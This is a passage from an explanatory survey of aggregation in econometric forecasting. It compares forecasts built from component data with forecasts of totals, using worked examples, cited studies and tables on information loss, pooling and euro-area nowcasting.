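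Edwards and Orcutt also mentioned Grunfeld and Griliches's approach of comparing equations fitted to real data. Real data come from the economy that the forecaster cares about, but nobody knows the true coefficients. In a simulation, the researcher can measure every error exactly, but the results apply to real companies only to the extent that the artificial ones resemble them.

### Grouping 5,400 banks

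Economists can also aggregate data partially, and sometimes have to. In the mid-1960s a committee led by the economist Richard Ruggles urged the American government to create a Federal Data Center for research, and congressional hearings on the idea turned to privacy. An agency can protect individual companies by publishing averages for small groups of them. Feige and Watts (1972), in *An Investigation of the Consequences of Partial Aggregation of Micro-Economic Data*, asked what researchers would lose by using such averages instead of data on each company.

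They developed two measures. The first is the divergence between estimates from the grouped data and estimates from the original data. The second is the fraction of useful information that remains after grouping, which determines how precise the estimates can be. They applied both to financial reports from nearly 5,400 member banks of the Federal Reserve System, so this test did not depend on an invented economy. The experiment covered 420 combinations of 20 regression models, three levels of aggregation and seven rules for ordering the banks before grouping them.

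The ordering rule matters because a regression learns from differences in the explanatory variable, and averaging removes the differences within each group. Six banks whose x values run from 1 to 6 show how much can depend on it:

| Pairs of banks | Average x in each pair | Share of the variation in x that survives |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 91% |
| Random pairs | Varies | 40% on average |
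| (1, 6), (2, 5), (3, 4) | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0% |

If the disturbances are independent and have equal variances, grouping keeps the same share of the information about the slope as it keeps of the variation in x. Grouping banks with similar x values therefore loses the least information, while combining banks with high and low values can lose all of it. Random groups lose more as they get larger. In a large sample, random groups of ten keep only about a tenth of the information, while groups of ten banks with adjacent x values keep nearly all of it.

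Ordering the banks by the outcome is also a mistake, because it puts banks with unusually high disturbances together, so averaging no longer cancels the disturbances. If x and y are normally distributed, the true slope is 1, and x explains half the variation in y, then large groups formed this way give an estimated slope of about 2. The estimate still looks precise because the grouped points lie close to a line, so an agency needs to measure divergence as well as lost information.

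The agency also has to choose one grouping for many users. Grouping banks by size would preserve the information in a regression on size, but the groups could be almost random with respect to the interest rates the banks charge. An economist studying interest rates would then lose most of the information. This is a good reason to test the rules on 20 models instead of one.

These results concern the accuracy of coefficients, so they aren't direct evidence about forecasts of totals. They do show that the number of groups is a poor guide to how much information remains, because a few groups of similar units can retain more than many groups of dissimilar ones.

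### When the micro equation is wrong

In a simulation, the economist knows the right micro equation. Grunfeld and Griliches had argued that forecasters don't know it, because real micro equations leave out influences that units share. More observations don't solve this problem, because they only make the estimate of the wrong coefficient more precise.

In the example of the 100 companies, with r equal to 0.3, each company's investment now rises by 0.5 for every unit of its own x and by 0.005 for every unit of total x. If every company's x rises by 1, each company's investment rises by 0.5 + 0.005 × 100 = 1. An economist who pools the data but leaves out total x will get a coefficient of about 0.65, however many years of data there are. That is 0.5 plus 0.005 times 30.7, the amount by which total x typically rises when one company's x rises by 1. The macro equation correctly gives 1 for the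 total, but summing the companies' predictions would miss about a third of any change in total investment caused by x.

Edwards and Orcutt were separately worried about differing behaviour, so their finding that component data remain valuable in that case is not a reply to Grunfeld and Griliches.

Component data offer a partial remedy. The economist can subtract each year's average from the companies' figures, which removes any influence that affects them all equally, and estimate the 0.5 accurately from the remaining differences. Totals alone could never separate the effect of a company's own x from the effect of total x. But a forecast of total investment also needs the 0.005, and the economist has only twenty yearly movements in total x to estimate it from. Adding another hundred companies would help little. It would also do little to improve estimates of the effects of interest rates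 or a national tax, which are the same for every company in a given year. Component data are most useful for estimating responses to circumstances that differ between units.

Orcutt's later work suggests that he saw the need for such influences. Cheng describes a larger household model that Orcutt and his colleagues completed in 1976 at the Urban Institute in Washington. Because the household sector "does not operate in a vacuum", as Orcutt's team put it, they also designed a model of national output, investment and unemployment. The household model would pass employment and population figures to the national model, which would pass income figures back. The national model was unfinished in 1976, so the published simulations did not use it. But in planning it, they accepted Grunfeld and Griliches's premise that individual decisions depend on totals.

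The Wisconsin project also shows how hard it was to find good micro equations. In 1964 Orcutt's team tried to build a working model from its household data. The team had the survey laboratory, the computers and several leading econometricians, but the results were too poor to use. The Ford Foundation, the project's largest sponsor, later withdrew its support, and Orcutt resigned in 1966. Cheng attributes the failure partly to the institute's organisation, which left members free to pursue their own research. Even so, the failure suggests that data rich in information may be of little use until someone finds equations that can exploit it.

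In their *Introduction* (1980) to a conference volume on microsimulation, Barbara Bergmann, Gunnar Eliasson and Orcutt still argued that macro models have the serious drawback of preventing the efficient use of good micro data, which is true of models estimated only on totals.

### Who proposed bottom-up forecasting?

Some later writers credit Orcutt with first proposing the bottom-up method in the 1968 paper, *Data Aggregation and Information Loss*. *Reconciliation Methods*, Nixtla's documentation for a widely available forecasting package, includes this claim. But the method is older, since Orcutt proposed in 1957 to predict totals by simulating individual units and adding up the results. Grunfeld and Griliches also summed the predictions of company equations in 1960, and they treated this as an ordinary alternative, not as an invention.

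The attribution also confuses estimation with forecasting. Hyndman and colleagues write that Orcutt and his co-authors found a substantial loss of information and that the bottom-up method "therefore" gives more accurate forecasts. The conclusion about accuracy does not follow from the loss of information alone. If all companies share the coefficient b, an economist can estimate it better from pooled company data and multiply it by total x. Multiplying it by each company's x and adding up the results gives exactly the same forecast, so forecasting the companies separately adds nothing.

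## How much information a total loses when the process is known

In the example of the 100 companies, the forecaster knew next year's x's. Usually a forecaster knows only the past, so component data help only if the components' histories contain useful information that the total's history does not. Suppose the forecaster knows the exact process that generates every component, so there are no coefficients to estimate. Forecasts from the components and from the total then differ only in the information they use.

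A forecaster who has the components' histories can add them up to get the total's history, and so could always make the direct forecast. The best forecast from the components therefore cannot have a higher MSE than the best forecast from the total. Hendry and Hubrich give a proof that also measures the loss. Let y be next period's total, f its expected value given the components' histories, and g its expected value given only the total's history. The error of the direct forecast is

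y − g = (y − f) + (f − g)

The forecaster could calculate f − g from the components' histories, and nothing in those histories is correlated with y − f. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and

MSE of g = MSE of f + average of (f − g)²

The loss is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so it is zero only if they are always equal. Both forecasts are right on average, but the one from the total is less precise.

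The theorem concerns data, not the level at which to forecast. Hendry and Hubrich show that predicting the total directly from all the histories gives f, and so does predicting each component from them and adding up the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells two products, A and B, and measure the sales of each as a deviation from their normal level. Nine-tenths of any deviation in A's sales carries over to the next period, while B's sales are pure noise:

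Aₜ = 0.9Aₜ₋₁ + eₜ
Bₜ = nₜ

The shocks e and n are independent and each have variance 1. The best forecast from the components is 0.9 times A's latest sales plus zero for B. Its error is the sum of next period's e and n, so the MSE is 2.

To find the best forecast from total sales S, subtract 0.9Sₜ₋₁ from Sₜ:

Sₜ − 0.9Sₜ₋₁ = eₜ + nₜ − 0.9nₜ₋₁

The right-hand side has a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.81 = 2.81. Its covariance with its own value one period earlier is −0.9, because nₜ₋₁ appears in both, and at longer gaps the covariance is zero. A series with this pattern can also be written as uₜ − θuₜ₋₁, where uₜ is the part of Sₜ that past totals cannot predict. If u has variance σ², matching the variance and the covariance gives

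σ²(1 + θ²) = 2.81
σ²θ = 0.9

Substituting θ = 0.9/σ² into the upper equation and multiplying by σ² gives

σ⁴ − 2.81σ² + 0.81 = 0

The solutions are 2.48 and 0.33. The smaller one would make θ about 2.8, and the weights on older totals would then grow without limit, so the forecaster could not recover u from past totals. The MSE of the direct forecast is therefore 2.48, with θ equal to 0.36. Statisticians call Sₜ an ARMA(1,1) process because it depends on one of its own past values and one past shock.

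Losing the component data raises the MSE by 24%. The direct forecast, in terms of past totals, is 0.54Sₜ + 0.19Sₜ₋₁ + 0.07Sₜ₋₂ and so on. Suppose sales have been normal for a long time and the total then jumps by 10. The best forecast for next period is 9 above normal if A caused the jump and 0 above normal if B did. A forecaster who sees only the total can't tell which caused it, so has to forecast 5.4 above normal.

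If B's sales also carry over at a rate of 0.9, it no longer matters which product caused the jump. The total then follows Sₜ = 0.9Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ + nₜ, and both forecasts have an MSE of 2. The loss grows as the two coefficients move apart:

| Share of B's deviation that carries over | MSE from components | MSE from the total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1% |
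| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 7% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 24% |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 3.01 | 50% |
| −0.9 | 2.00 | 3.62 | 81% |

Forecasting the total directly therefore loses little accuracy when the components behave only somewhat differently. The loss is large only when they behave very differently, such as when deviations persist in one and reverse in the other, and both vary enough to affect the total noticeably. In the example where B is noise, the increase falls from 24% to less than 1% if the standard deviation of B's shocks is 0.1 instead of 1.

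The loss also shrinks as the forecast horizon lengthens. In the same example it is 14% at two periods, 3.5% at six and less than 1% at twelve, because A's current sales become less useful for predicting its future sales. Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, shows that the two forecasts always converge if the series are stationary, meaning that they keep returning to a fixed level. They need not converge if a component wanders without returning. If A's deviations carried over in full, the direct forecast's MSE would be higher by 0.62 at every horizon.

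### When the total's own past is enough

The components in the example don't affect each other, but many real ones do. Let aᵢⱼ be the effect of a one-unit rise in component j on component i in the next period. Adding up the effects on all the components gives cⱼ, the effect of that rise on the next total. Then

next total = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + shocks

If every cⱼ equals c, the next total is c times the current total plus shocks, so how the current total divides among the components makes no difference. This is the dynamic counterpart of Theil's case in which all the micro coefficients are equal. If the total is a weighted sum, the same result requires each component's effect on the next total to be proportional to its weight.

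Kohn (1982), in *When is an aggregate of a time series efficiently forecast by its past?*, found the necessary and sufficient conditions under which a total's own history is enough to forecast it efficiently. Later writers call this property poolability. Gehman and Wei, in *Spatial Aggregation of STAR(11) Models*, state the condition for processes with one lag, in a form that also covers grouping many series into several subtotals. For a single total, the condition reduces to equal values of cⱼ.

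Tiao and Guttman (1980), in *Forecasting contemporal aggregates of multiple time series*, studied the efficiency of aggregation when the components are moving averages, which depend only on current and recent shocks. If each component depends on the current shocks and those of one period earlier, forecasts from the total are as accurate as forecasts from the components when last period's shocks all have the same effect on the total. Suppose instead that half of last period's shock to A adds to A's current sales, while half of last period's shock to B subtracts from B's. The two effects cancel in the total's autocorrelation, so total sales look like pure noise with a variance of 2.5, but a forecaster with the component data can reduce the MSE to 2.

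Lütkepohl's condition, from work he published in 1984 and 1987, also applies to processes with longer memory. At every later date, a shock to one component must have the same effect on the total, per unit of that component's weight, as an equal shock to any other. Independent components must therefore all have the same pattern of autocorrelation. Lütkepohl calls this very restrictive and concludes that, when the process is known, component data will probably improve short-term forecasts in typical cases.

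Equivalently, the direct forecast loses nothing if the components' past values add no predictive power to an equation that already contains the total's past. Gehman and Wei describe a test that Kohn built on this condition. The forecaster fits an equation for the total, adds past values of the components, and tests whether their coefficients differ from zero.

The condition fails easily in regional data. In *Aggregation of regional economic time series with different spatial correlation structures*, Arbia, Bee and Espa place regions on a square grid, where each region depends on its own past and on the average past of its neighbours. On a two-by-two grid, every region has two neighbours and the same influence on the total, so the total's own past is enough to forecast it. On a three-by-three grid, a corner region counts for a third of the neighbours' average in each of two regions, while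 the central region counts for a third in each of four. If the coefficients on a region's own past and on its neighbours' average are both 0.45, a one-unit rise in a corner region adds 0.75 to the next total, and a one-unit rise in the central region adds 1.05.

Gehman and Wei simulated sixteen such regions to measure how much the failure raises forecast error. They combined the regions into one, two, four or eight areas and compared forecasts from the area data with forecasts from the regional data. Using the area data usually raised the MSE by about 1% or less, but the increase was 3% to over 5% in some cases where regions depended most strongly on their neighbours. They estimated both models on 200 periods of data, so these figures include estimation error as well as lost information. Even so, they are consistent with the small losses in the table above for components that behave almost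 alike. *Measuring the advantages of contemporaneous aggregation in forecasting* (Li and Wei, 2024) gives a way to estimate the difference in MSE from data without first choosing how many lags the process has.

When series wander without a fixed level, the information lost in their total depends on how they adjust to one another. Suppose prices in two regions wander this way but never drift far apart, which economists call cointegration. If each region closes a tenth of the gap every period, the adjustments cancel and the gap does not help predict the total. If only one region adjusts, the gap does predict the total, but it cannot be recovered from the total's own history. *Forecasting an aggregate of cointegrated disaggregates* (2000) derives the conditions under which forecasts from the total and from its components are equal, and a test for those conditions. In its simulations, forecast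 performance was closely related to whether a system met them.

### How correlated shocks change the loss

None of these conditions mentions the correlation between the components' shocks. Unless the shocks to one component can be calculated exactly from the others, the dynamics alone decide whether the total loses information. The correlation affects how much it loses. In the example where A persists and B is noise, the results are:

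| Correlation between the shocks to A and B | MSE from components | MSE from the total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 69% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 3.80 | 3.85 | 1% |

Component data are more valuable when the shocks to the two products' sales are negatively correlated. A can then rise while B falls with hardly any change in the total, so a forecaster who sees only the total misses a rise in A that will last. When the same events raise both products' sales, a jump in the total is a good guide to what happened to each.

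### Why separate component forecasts can lose

The theorem's guarantee applies to a forecast that uses all the components' histories together. Many bottom-up forecasts instead predict each component from its own past alone. A forecast of B that ignores A's history leaves out information, so the sum of such forecasts may be less accurate than the direct forecast, even when the coefficients are known.

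Suppose that product A draws customers from product B with a delay, so that each unit of A's sales above normal reduces B's sales in the next period:

| Effect of A on B's next sales | Joint forecast of A and B | Separate forecasts, added up | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| −0.3 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| −0.6 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 2.10 |
| −0.9 | 2.00 | 3.26 | 2.00 |

The figures are one-step MSEs for total sales. In the last row, the 0.9 units that carry over in A's sales offset the 0.9 units that B loses. Next period's total is then e + n, so the direct forecast is as good as the joint one. The separate forecast of A correctly predicts that A's high sales will continue. The separate forecast of B uses only B's past sales to estimate how many customers A will take, and its error variance is 2.26. Adding A's error variance of 1 gives 3.26.

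Between the second and third rows of figures, the direct forecast goes from roughly level with the separate forecasts to clearly ahead of them. At an effect of about −0.305, the two methods have exactly the same MSE, although their forecasts differ and neither is as good as the joint one. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2009), in *What do we know about comparing aggregate and disaggregate forecasts?*, argue more generally that Lütkepohl's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the direct forecast and the sum of separate forecasts to have equal MSEs. They also derive the exact condition for two components that follow moving averages with one lag.

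Giacomini and Granger conclude in *Aggregation of Space-Time Processes* that ignoring the correlation between regions makes forecasts highly inaccurate even when the correlation is weak. That seems too strong for two components, since an effect of −0.1 in the example raises the MSE of the separate forecasts only from 2 to 2.04. But weak effects add up when there are many components. Suppose that each of 100 regions has a value equal to 0.9 times last period's average across all the regions, plus an independent shock with a variance of 1. A one-unit rise in one region then raises each other region by only 0.009 in the next period. The total equals 0.9 times its previous value plus the sum of the shocks, so the direct forecast has the lowest possible MSE, 100. Adding up the separate forecasts gives an MSE of about 387 for the total. Each region's own history is mostly noise, so each separate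 forecast misses most of the shared movement, and all 100 miss it in the same direction.

This is a dynamic form of Grunfeld and Griliches's argument about the omitted total. It does not contradict the theorem, since a forecaster who predicted every region from the past of all the regions would also reach an MSE of 100. Arbia and colleagues report that Giacomini and Granger, assuming known coefficients, ranked the joint forecast above both alternatives, except under poolability, when the direct forecast equals it. Which of the two alternatives is better depends on the process.

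### Changing and random weights

The theorem assumed that the forecaster can calculate the total from the components, which requires knowing the weights, but weights often change. Unemployment in the European Union is an average of national rates weighted by each country's labour force, and a country's weight is zero until it joins. In the euro-area price index, Hendry and Hubrich found that the weight of unprocessed food fell by almost 9% in a single year around 2000, and that the weight of energy fell by 6.5% in 1999 before rising again.

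If past weights are unknown, the total's history cannot be computed from the components' histories, so a forecast from the components alone is not guaranteed to beat the direct forecast. Lütkepohl restores the guarantee by including the past of both the total and the components. With fixed weights, the total's past would add nothing to a complete set of components, but with random weights it provides information about the weights.

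Random weights also create a loss where fixed weights would not. Lütkepohl shows that when independent components all carry over at the same rate, a total whose weights vary randomly from period to period does not carry over at that rate. Suppose A and B both carry over at 0.9 and the total is their weighted average. With fixed weights of one half, the forecasts from the components and from the total both have an MSE of 0.50. If A's weight instead varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently each period, and B's weight is the remainder, the forecast from the components has an MSE of 0.61 and the best linear forecast from the total's past has 0.68. Whenever A and B differ, a change in the weights moves the total for one period, and a forecaster who sees only the total can't distinguish that movement from a lasting change in the components.

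A forecaster who knew the next period's weights could reduce the MSE to 0.52. Past weights don't help predict them in this example because each period's weights are independent, but real weights tend to persist and are sometimes known in advance. Brueggemann and Luetkepohl studied output growth in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They weighted each country's growth by its share of output in the previous quarter, so the weights for a forecast one quarter ahead were already available.

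They compared forecasts for this series and for growth in the money supply of Germany, France and Italy, using estimated models. For money growth, predicting each country's growth rate and weight separately and combining the results was more accurate than forecasting the total directly in 31 of 32 comparisons. One quarter ahead, it reduced the root mean squared error by 0.5% to 17%. For output growth, the same method was less accurate than the direct forecast in all eight one-quarter comparisons that ran to the end of 2010, though it was more accurate in most of those that stopped before the 2008 recession. The method uses component data as well as weights, so we can't attribute its success with money growth to the weights alone.

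Changing weights can also favour the direct forecast. A shift in the weights changes how much each component's past matters for the total, so an equation that was right under the old weights becomes wrong. Hendry and Hubrich note that predicting the total directly could well be more accurate than adding up component forecasts if the weights and the components' coefficients change more than the coefficients of an equation for the total.

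## Estimation error, measurement error and differing components

The theorem in the previous section assumed that the forecaster knows the coefficients. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them, often from a few dozen observations and from data that contain errors. *Comparisons of aggregate variable forecasts using aggregate and disaggregate models* (1983) describes the resulting trade-off between bias and variance, both of which contribute to mean squared error. Differences among components bias an aggregate equation, which favours using component data, but data and specification errors raise the variance of component forecasts, which favours using the total.

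### Bias and variance in a forecast of the total

Let component i again follow yᵢ = bᵢxᵢ + eᵢ. A forecaster multiplies xᵢ by an estimated coefficient b̂ᵢ, which would settle at some value βᵢ if the sample were long enough. The error in the forecast of the total is then

Σeᵢ + Σ(bᵢ − βᵢ)xᵢ + Σ(βᵢ − b̂ᵢ)xᵢ

No method can avoid the disturbances, Σeᵢ. The middle term is the bias from treating different components alike. Correctly specified separate equations avoid this bias because βᵢ equals bᵢ, but a macro equation applies one coefficient to all the components. The last term is estimation error, the only part that shrinks as the sample grows.

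If the components' disturbances are independent, a bottom-up forecast has about as much estimation error as a direct forecast, even though it needs many more coefficients. With N components, T periods and a disturbance variance of σ² for each component, each slope adds about σ²/T to the MSE, or Nσ²/T altogether. The macro equation has only one slope, but its disturbance has a variance of Nσ², so it also adds about Nσ²/T.

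The macro equation gains an advantage when disturbances offset each other. For example, a company might sell two products whose unexpected changes in sales come mostly from customers switching between them. If each product's disturbance has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8, the disturbance in total sales has a variance of only 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. Suppose the x's are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the coefficients are 0.8 and 1.2. In a long sample the macro coefficient is 1, so the macro equation misses 0.2(x₂ − x₁), which has variance 0.08.

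Estimating one slope from T periods adds 1/(T − 2) times the equation's error variance, which is more exact than the 1/T used above. This comes to 2/(T − 2) for the two separate equations and 0.48/(T − 2) for the macro equation.

| Periods of data | Estimation error, separate equations | Estimation error, macro equation | MSE, separate equations | MSE, macro equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.650 | 0.540 |
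| 21 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.453 | 0.493 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.420 | 0.485 |

The macro equation forecasts better with fewer than 21 periods and worse with more, because its bias of 0.08 does not shrink as periods are added. If the coefficients were 0.9 and 1.1, the bias would be 0.02 and the two methods would tie at 81 periods.

Better estimation would also change the result. A forecaster who knew the correlation could estimate the two equations jointly, because a surprise in one product's sales is a good guide to the surprise in the other's. This would cut the estimation error of the separate equations by almost two-thirds, and they would become more accurate than the macro equation after only a few periods.

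### When totals are more accurate than their parts

Aigner and Goldfeld (1974), in *Estimation and Prediction from Aggregate Data when Aggregates are Measured More Accurately*, studied the case where the total is right but the split among components is wrong. If a clerk records a sale under the wrong product, for example, one product's figure is too high and the other's too low, but total sales are correct. According to Pakes, Aigner and Goldfeld thought such errors explained Grunfeld and Griliches's results better than Grunfeld and Griliches's own argument about missing influences.

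Such errors in y make the separate equations noisier, as the offsetting disturbances above do, and a longer sample reduces the harm. Errors in x bias the coefficients however long the sample is.

To see when this favours the macro equation, let each component's recorded x equal its true value, with variance s², plus a recording error with variance m². All components respond to the true x with the same coefficient b. In a large sample, least squares on the recorded values gives λb, where

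λ = s²/(s² + m²)

The coefficient is too small because only part of the recorded movement in x is real. The macro equation gives Λb, where

Λ = S²/(S² + M²)

S² = Ns²[1 + (N − 1)r]

M² = Nm²[1 + (N − 1)c]

Here r is the correlation between the true x's of any two components, and c is the correlation between their recording errors. The macro coefficient is therefore closer to b whenever r is greater than c.

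Both methods forecast total y as a multiple of recorded total x. The macro equation's multiple, Λb, is the one with the lowest MSE, so the MSE of the summed micro equations is higher by

b²(Λ − λ)²(S² + M²)

With two companies, b = 1, s² = 1, m² = 0.25 and r = 0.5, λ is 0.8. If the recording errors offset each other exactly, total x is correct and Λ is 1. The micro equations then understate the response to any change in total x by a fifth, which adds 0.12 to their MSE. If the errors are independent instead, Λ is 0.86, and measurement error adds only 0.01 more to the MSE of the micro equations than to that of the macro equation.

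Independent measurement errors matter far more in a large total. With 100 such companies, Λ is 0.995 and the micro equations' extra MSE is 193, while the disturbances contribute 100 if each has a variance of 1. The measurement errors largely cancel in total x, but every company's coefficient is still a fifth too low.

Differing coefficients put the macro equation at a disadvantage here too. If the two companies with an exact total have coefficients of 1 − d and 1 + d, the error variance beyond the disturbances is d² for the macro equation and 0.12 + 0.68d² for the micro equations. The macro equation is better until d reaches about 0.6, when the coefficients are 0.4 and 1.6, so accurate totals can outweigh quite large differences in behaviour.

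Recording errors can also look like a missing influence. Suppose both companies have the same true coefficients, 1 on their own x and 0 on the total. An economist who relates each company's y to its own recorded x and the exact total will estimate 0.5 and 0.25 instead. Companies that actually responded to the total, as Grunfeld and Griliches proposed, could produce the same estimates from perfect data. Adding total x to each micro equation corrects the forecast of the total in both cases, because the two companies' predictions again sum to total x, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which explanation is right. But a government planning a subsidy for one company has to decide whether a rise of 1 in that company's x raises its y by 1 or, counting the rise in the total, by 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

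Pakes points out that errors in x alone would give the total a coefficient of the same sign as the component's own x, so opposite signs count against that explanation. In his data on research spending by 530 companies in 17 industries, a company's own past growth had a coefficient of 1.04 and its industry's average growth had one of 9.93. The average growth of its narrower product group had a coefficient of 0.03, with a standard error of 1.31. Independent recording errors should partly cancel in product-group averages too, so they cannot easily explain an effect that appears only at the industry level.

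### Precision in larger totals

Welsch and Kuh considered how the precision of a macro coefficient changes as the total takes in more units. In their model each unit's coefficient can vary from period to period, but all units share the same average. The macro coefficient is then an unbiased estimate of that average, and its variance is at most a constant multiple of

1/(Ts²[1 + (N − 1)r](1 − R²))

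where R² is the share of the variation in this explanatory total that the other explanatory totals account for. If r stays positive while N grows, the variance falls towards zero. With one explanatory variable, constant coefficients, 20 periods, r = 0.3 and variances of 1, the standard error falls from 0.116 with 10 units to 0.040 with 100.

Companies in one industry generally share its booms and slumps, so a positive r is plausible. But a larger total often includes companies that are less alike. If r drops from 0.3 to 0.03 as the total grows from 10 companies to 100, the standard error is still 0.112 and the extra 90 companies have added almost nothing. If the total cannot change much, r may even be negative, because one company's gain is then another's loss.

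Welsch and Kuh recommended aggregate data only to economists who lack most of the micro data, so they compared the macro coefficient with an estimate from a single unit.

Their assumption about the coefficients favours totals. Akkina (1974), in *Application of Random Coefficient Regression Models to the Aggregation Problem*, showed that when random micro coefficients have the same mean and variance, least squares on the totals is the most precise linear unbiased estimator of the macro coefficients. This result doesn't establish whether a forecaster could do better by modelling the units. If a company's coefficient departs from the average at random each period, its history doesn't help predict the next departure, so a separate equation offers no advantage. If the departure lasts, a separate equation can estimate it, but the macro equation can't.

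### A criterion and a test

Grunfeld and Griliches's criterion favours the method with the smaller sum of squared errors for the total. But least squares partly fits noise, so a fair comparison must account for the number of coefficients each method estimates. For a macro equation with k coefficients and T observations, dividing the sum of squared residuals by T − k gives an unbiased estimate of the disturbance variance.

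For the micro equations, Pesaran and colleagues needed the variance of a sum of disturbances that may be correlated, so they had to estimate a covariance for every pair of units. If both equations have k coefficients, an unbiased estimate comes from multiplying the two units' residuals in each period, adding up the products and dividing by

T − 2k + q

where q measures how far the explanatory variables in the two equations overlap. It equals k if they are the same and 1 if the equations have only a constant in common and their other variables are uncorrelated. With 20 periods and three coefficients, the divisor is therefore between 15 and 17. Adding all the variances and covariances gives the estimated error variance for the total, and the criterion selects whichever method has the smaller one. Their version also lets different units have different restrictions on their coefficients.

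The same article proposed a test of perfect aggregation, which compares the predictions of the summed micro equations with those of the macro equation. If aggregation is perfect, the two sets of predictions agree in every period, apart from sampling error. Either equal coefficients or stable shares can produce this agreement, so a test of equal coefficients alone would reject aggregation in some cases where it is harmless.

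Pesaran and colleagues applied both tools to employment data for 40 British industries from 1956 to 1984. Their equations were linear in logarithms and included past values. The test firmly rejected perfect aggregation for the 23 manufacturing industries and for all 40. The criterion strongly favoured the industry equations for the whole economy, but slightly favoured the aggregate equation for manufacturing.

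The manufacturing results are consistent, because the test detects whether aggregation causes any systematic error, while the criterion compares that error with the faults of the industry equations. Rejecting perfect aggregation is therefore not enough reason to abandon a macro equation. The results for the two totals may differ because manufacturers resemble one another more than they resemble farms, mines or banks, but the criterion alone cannot establish this.

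Differences between components matter a great deal in some applications. *Aggregation in Large Dynamic Panels* (Pesaran and Chudik, 2011) cites work on Japan by Hsiao and colleagues, who found stable money demand equations only in disaggregated data. They attributed the contrast with aggregate data to differing coefficients.

The 1989 criterion relies on least squares, which gives biased coefficients when an explanatory variable is correlated with the disturbance. Wages, for instance, may affect employment and also respond to it. Pesaran, Pierse and Lee (1994), in *Choice between Disaggregate and Aggregate Specifications Estimated by Instrumental Variables Methods*, extended the criterion and the tests to instrumental variables estimation, which uses outside variables to isolate movements in the explanatory variable that are unrelated to the disturbance. Economists also use this method when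 an explanatory variable is measured with error.

### Pooling components that differ

Separate equations and a macro equation are not the only choices. A forecaster can also add up predictions from a pooled equation, like the one for the 100 companies earlier. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, derived the cost of each way of using component data. With many components, the average MSE is approximately

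separate equations: σ² + h/T

pooled equation: σ² + Δ

Here σ² is the average disturbance variance, h/T is the loss of accuracy from estimating the separate coefficients, and Δ is the loss from ignoring the differences among them. Pooling is better when Δ is less than h/T. A longer sample reduces h/T but not Δ, so separate equations eventually forecast better unless the components are identical.

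Estimation error also depends on the current value of x. With one predictor and a constant, h is roughly σ² when every x is at its average and 5σ² when every x is two standard deviations away. With 40 periods of data, estimation error therefore adds about 2.5% to the MSE in the first case and 12.5% in the second. But differences in slopes also add more error to a pooled forecast when x is far from average, so pooling is not necessarily better in unusual conditions.

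They tested the methods on house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas and on 187 categories of consumer prices. For house prices, pooling reduced the average MSE by 8% relative to separate equations, though the ranking reversed when the predictors were close to their averages. For consumer prices, the separate equation was the worst of all the methods for 44% of the categories and the pooled equation for 40%. Empirical Bayes, an intermediate method, did better. It moves each component's estimated coefficients towards the average, and further when the components seem more alike. It beat the separate equations for 98% of the price categories and was never the worst method.

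Those results concern forecasts of the components, not of their total, but in a simple case the same choice suits both. Let N components have independent disturbances with variance σ², x's with variance s², and coefficients with a standard deviation of τ. Pooled and separate equations then tie at about

T = (1 − 1/N)σ²/(τ²s²)

whether the target is the total or the individual components. Correlation among the x's reduces the bias in the total and the saving in estimation error by the same proportion, so it drops out. With ten components, τ = 0.15 and variances of 1, the tie comes at 40 periods. If r is 0.3, pooling adds about 3.5% to the total's MSE with 20 periods of data, compared with 5% for separate equations. With 80 periods the figures are 2.1% and 1.3%.

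### Nowcasting the euro area

A nowcast estimates a figure for the current period before the official data appear. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025) nowcasts output growth in the 19-country euro area and compares four ways of using national data. Its equations have many possible predictors, so it uses a version of LASSO, a regression method that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

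They derived upper bounds on how fast the MSE falls as the data grow. In the table, N is the number of countries, T the number of periods, p the number of predictors per country, and s the number of predictors that matter, assumed to be the same in every equation.

| Method | Estimation error, upper bound on its order | Bias if coefficients differ |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-area growth on euro-area predictors | s²(log p)²/(NT) | Yes |
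| Euro-area growth on every country's predictors | s²(log pN)²/T | No |
| Pooled country equation, added up | s²(log p)²/(N²T) | Yes |
| Separate country equations, added up | s² log(pN) log p/T | No |

The countries' disturbances also add an error of order 1/N to every method. The pooled equation has the lowest bound because its coefficients are estimated from NT observations, while the aggregate equation's are estimated from only T. Babii and colleagues conclude that pooling is always better than the aggregate equation, and that whether it is better than the separate equations depends on how much the countries differ.

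The upper bounds can be much larger than the actual errors. The bound for separate equations does not account for estimation errors cancelling across countries. In the simple case at the start of this section, that cancelling made separate equations and a macro equation equally precise.

The bounds also assume that countries are independent, but euro-area economies share booms and recessions. Pesaran and Chudik recount Clive Granger's finding that, because of the grouping effect, variables that explain each unit well may explain almost none of the total if the units also share an unobserved influence. Adding more units does not average out that influence. The ranking can also fail when disturbances offset each other. In the two-product example, the macro equation has less estimation error than a pooled one.

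Babii and colleagues also tested the methods in simulations. The results below are for 20 units, each of which depends on its own past and on only one of its 50 possible predictors. Each figure is a method's MSE for the total divided by the pooled method's, so a figure below 1 means that the pooled method did worse.

| Standard deviation of coefficients | Separate, 35 periods | Separate, 100 periods | Aggregate, 35 periods | Aggregate, 100 periods |
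|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.14 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
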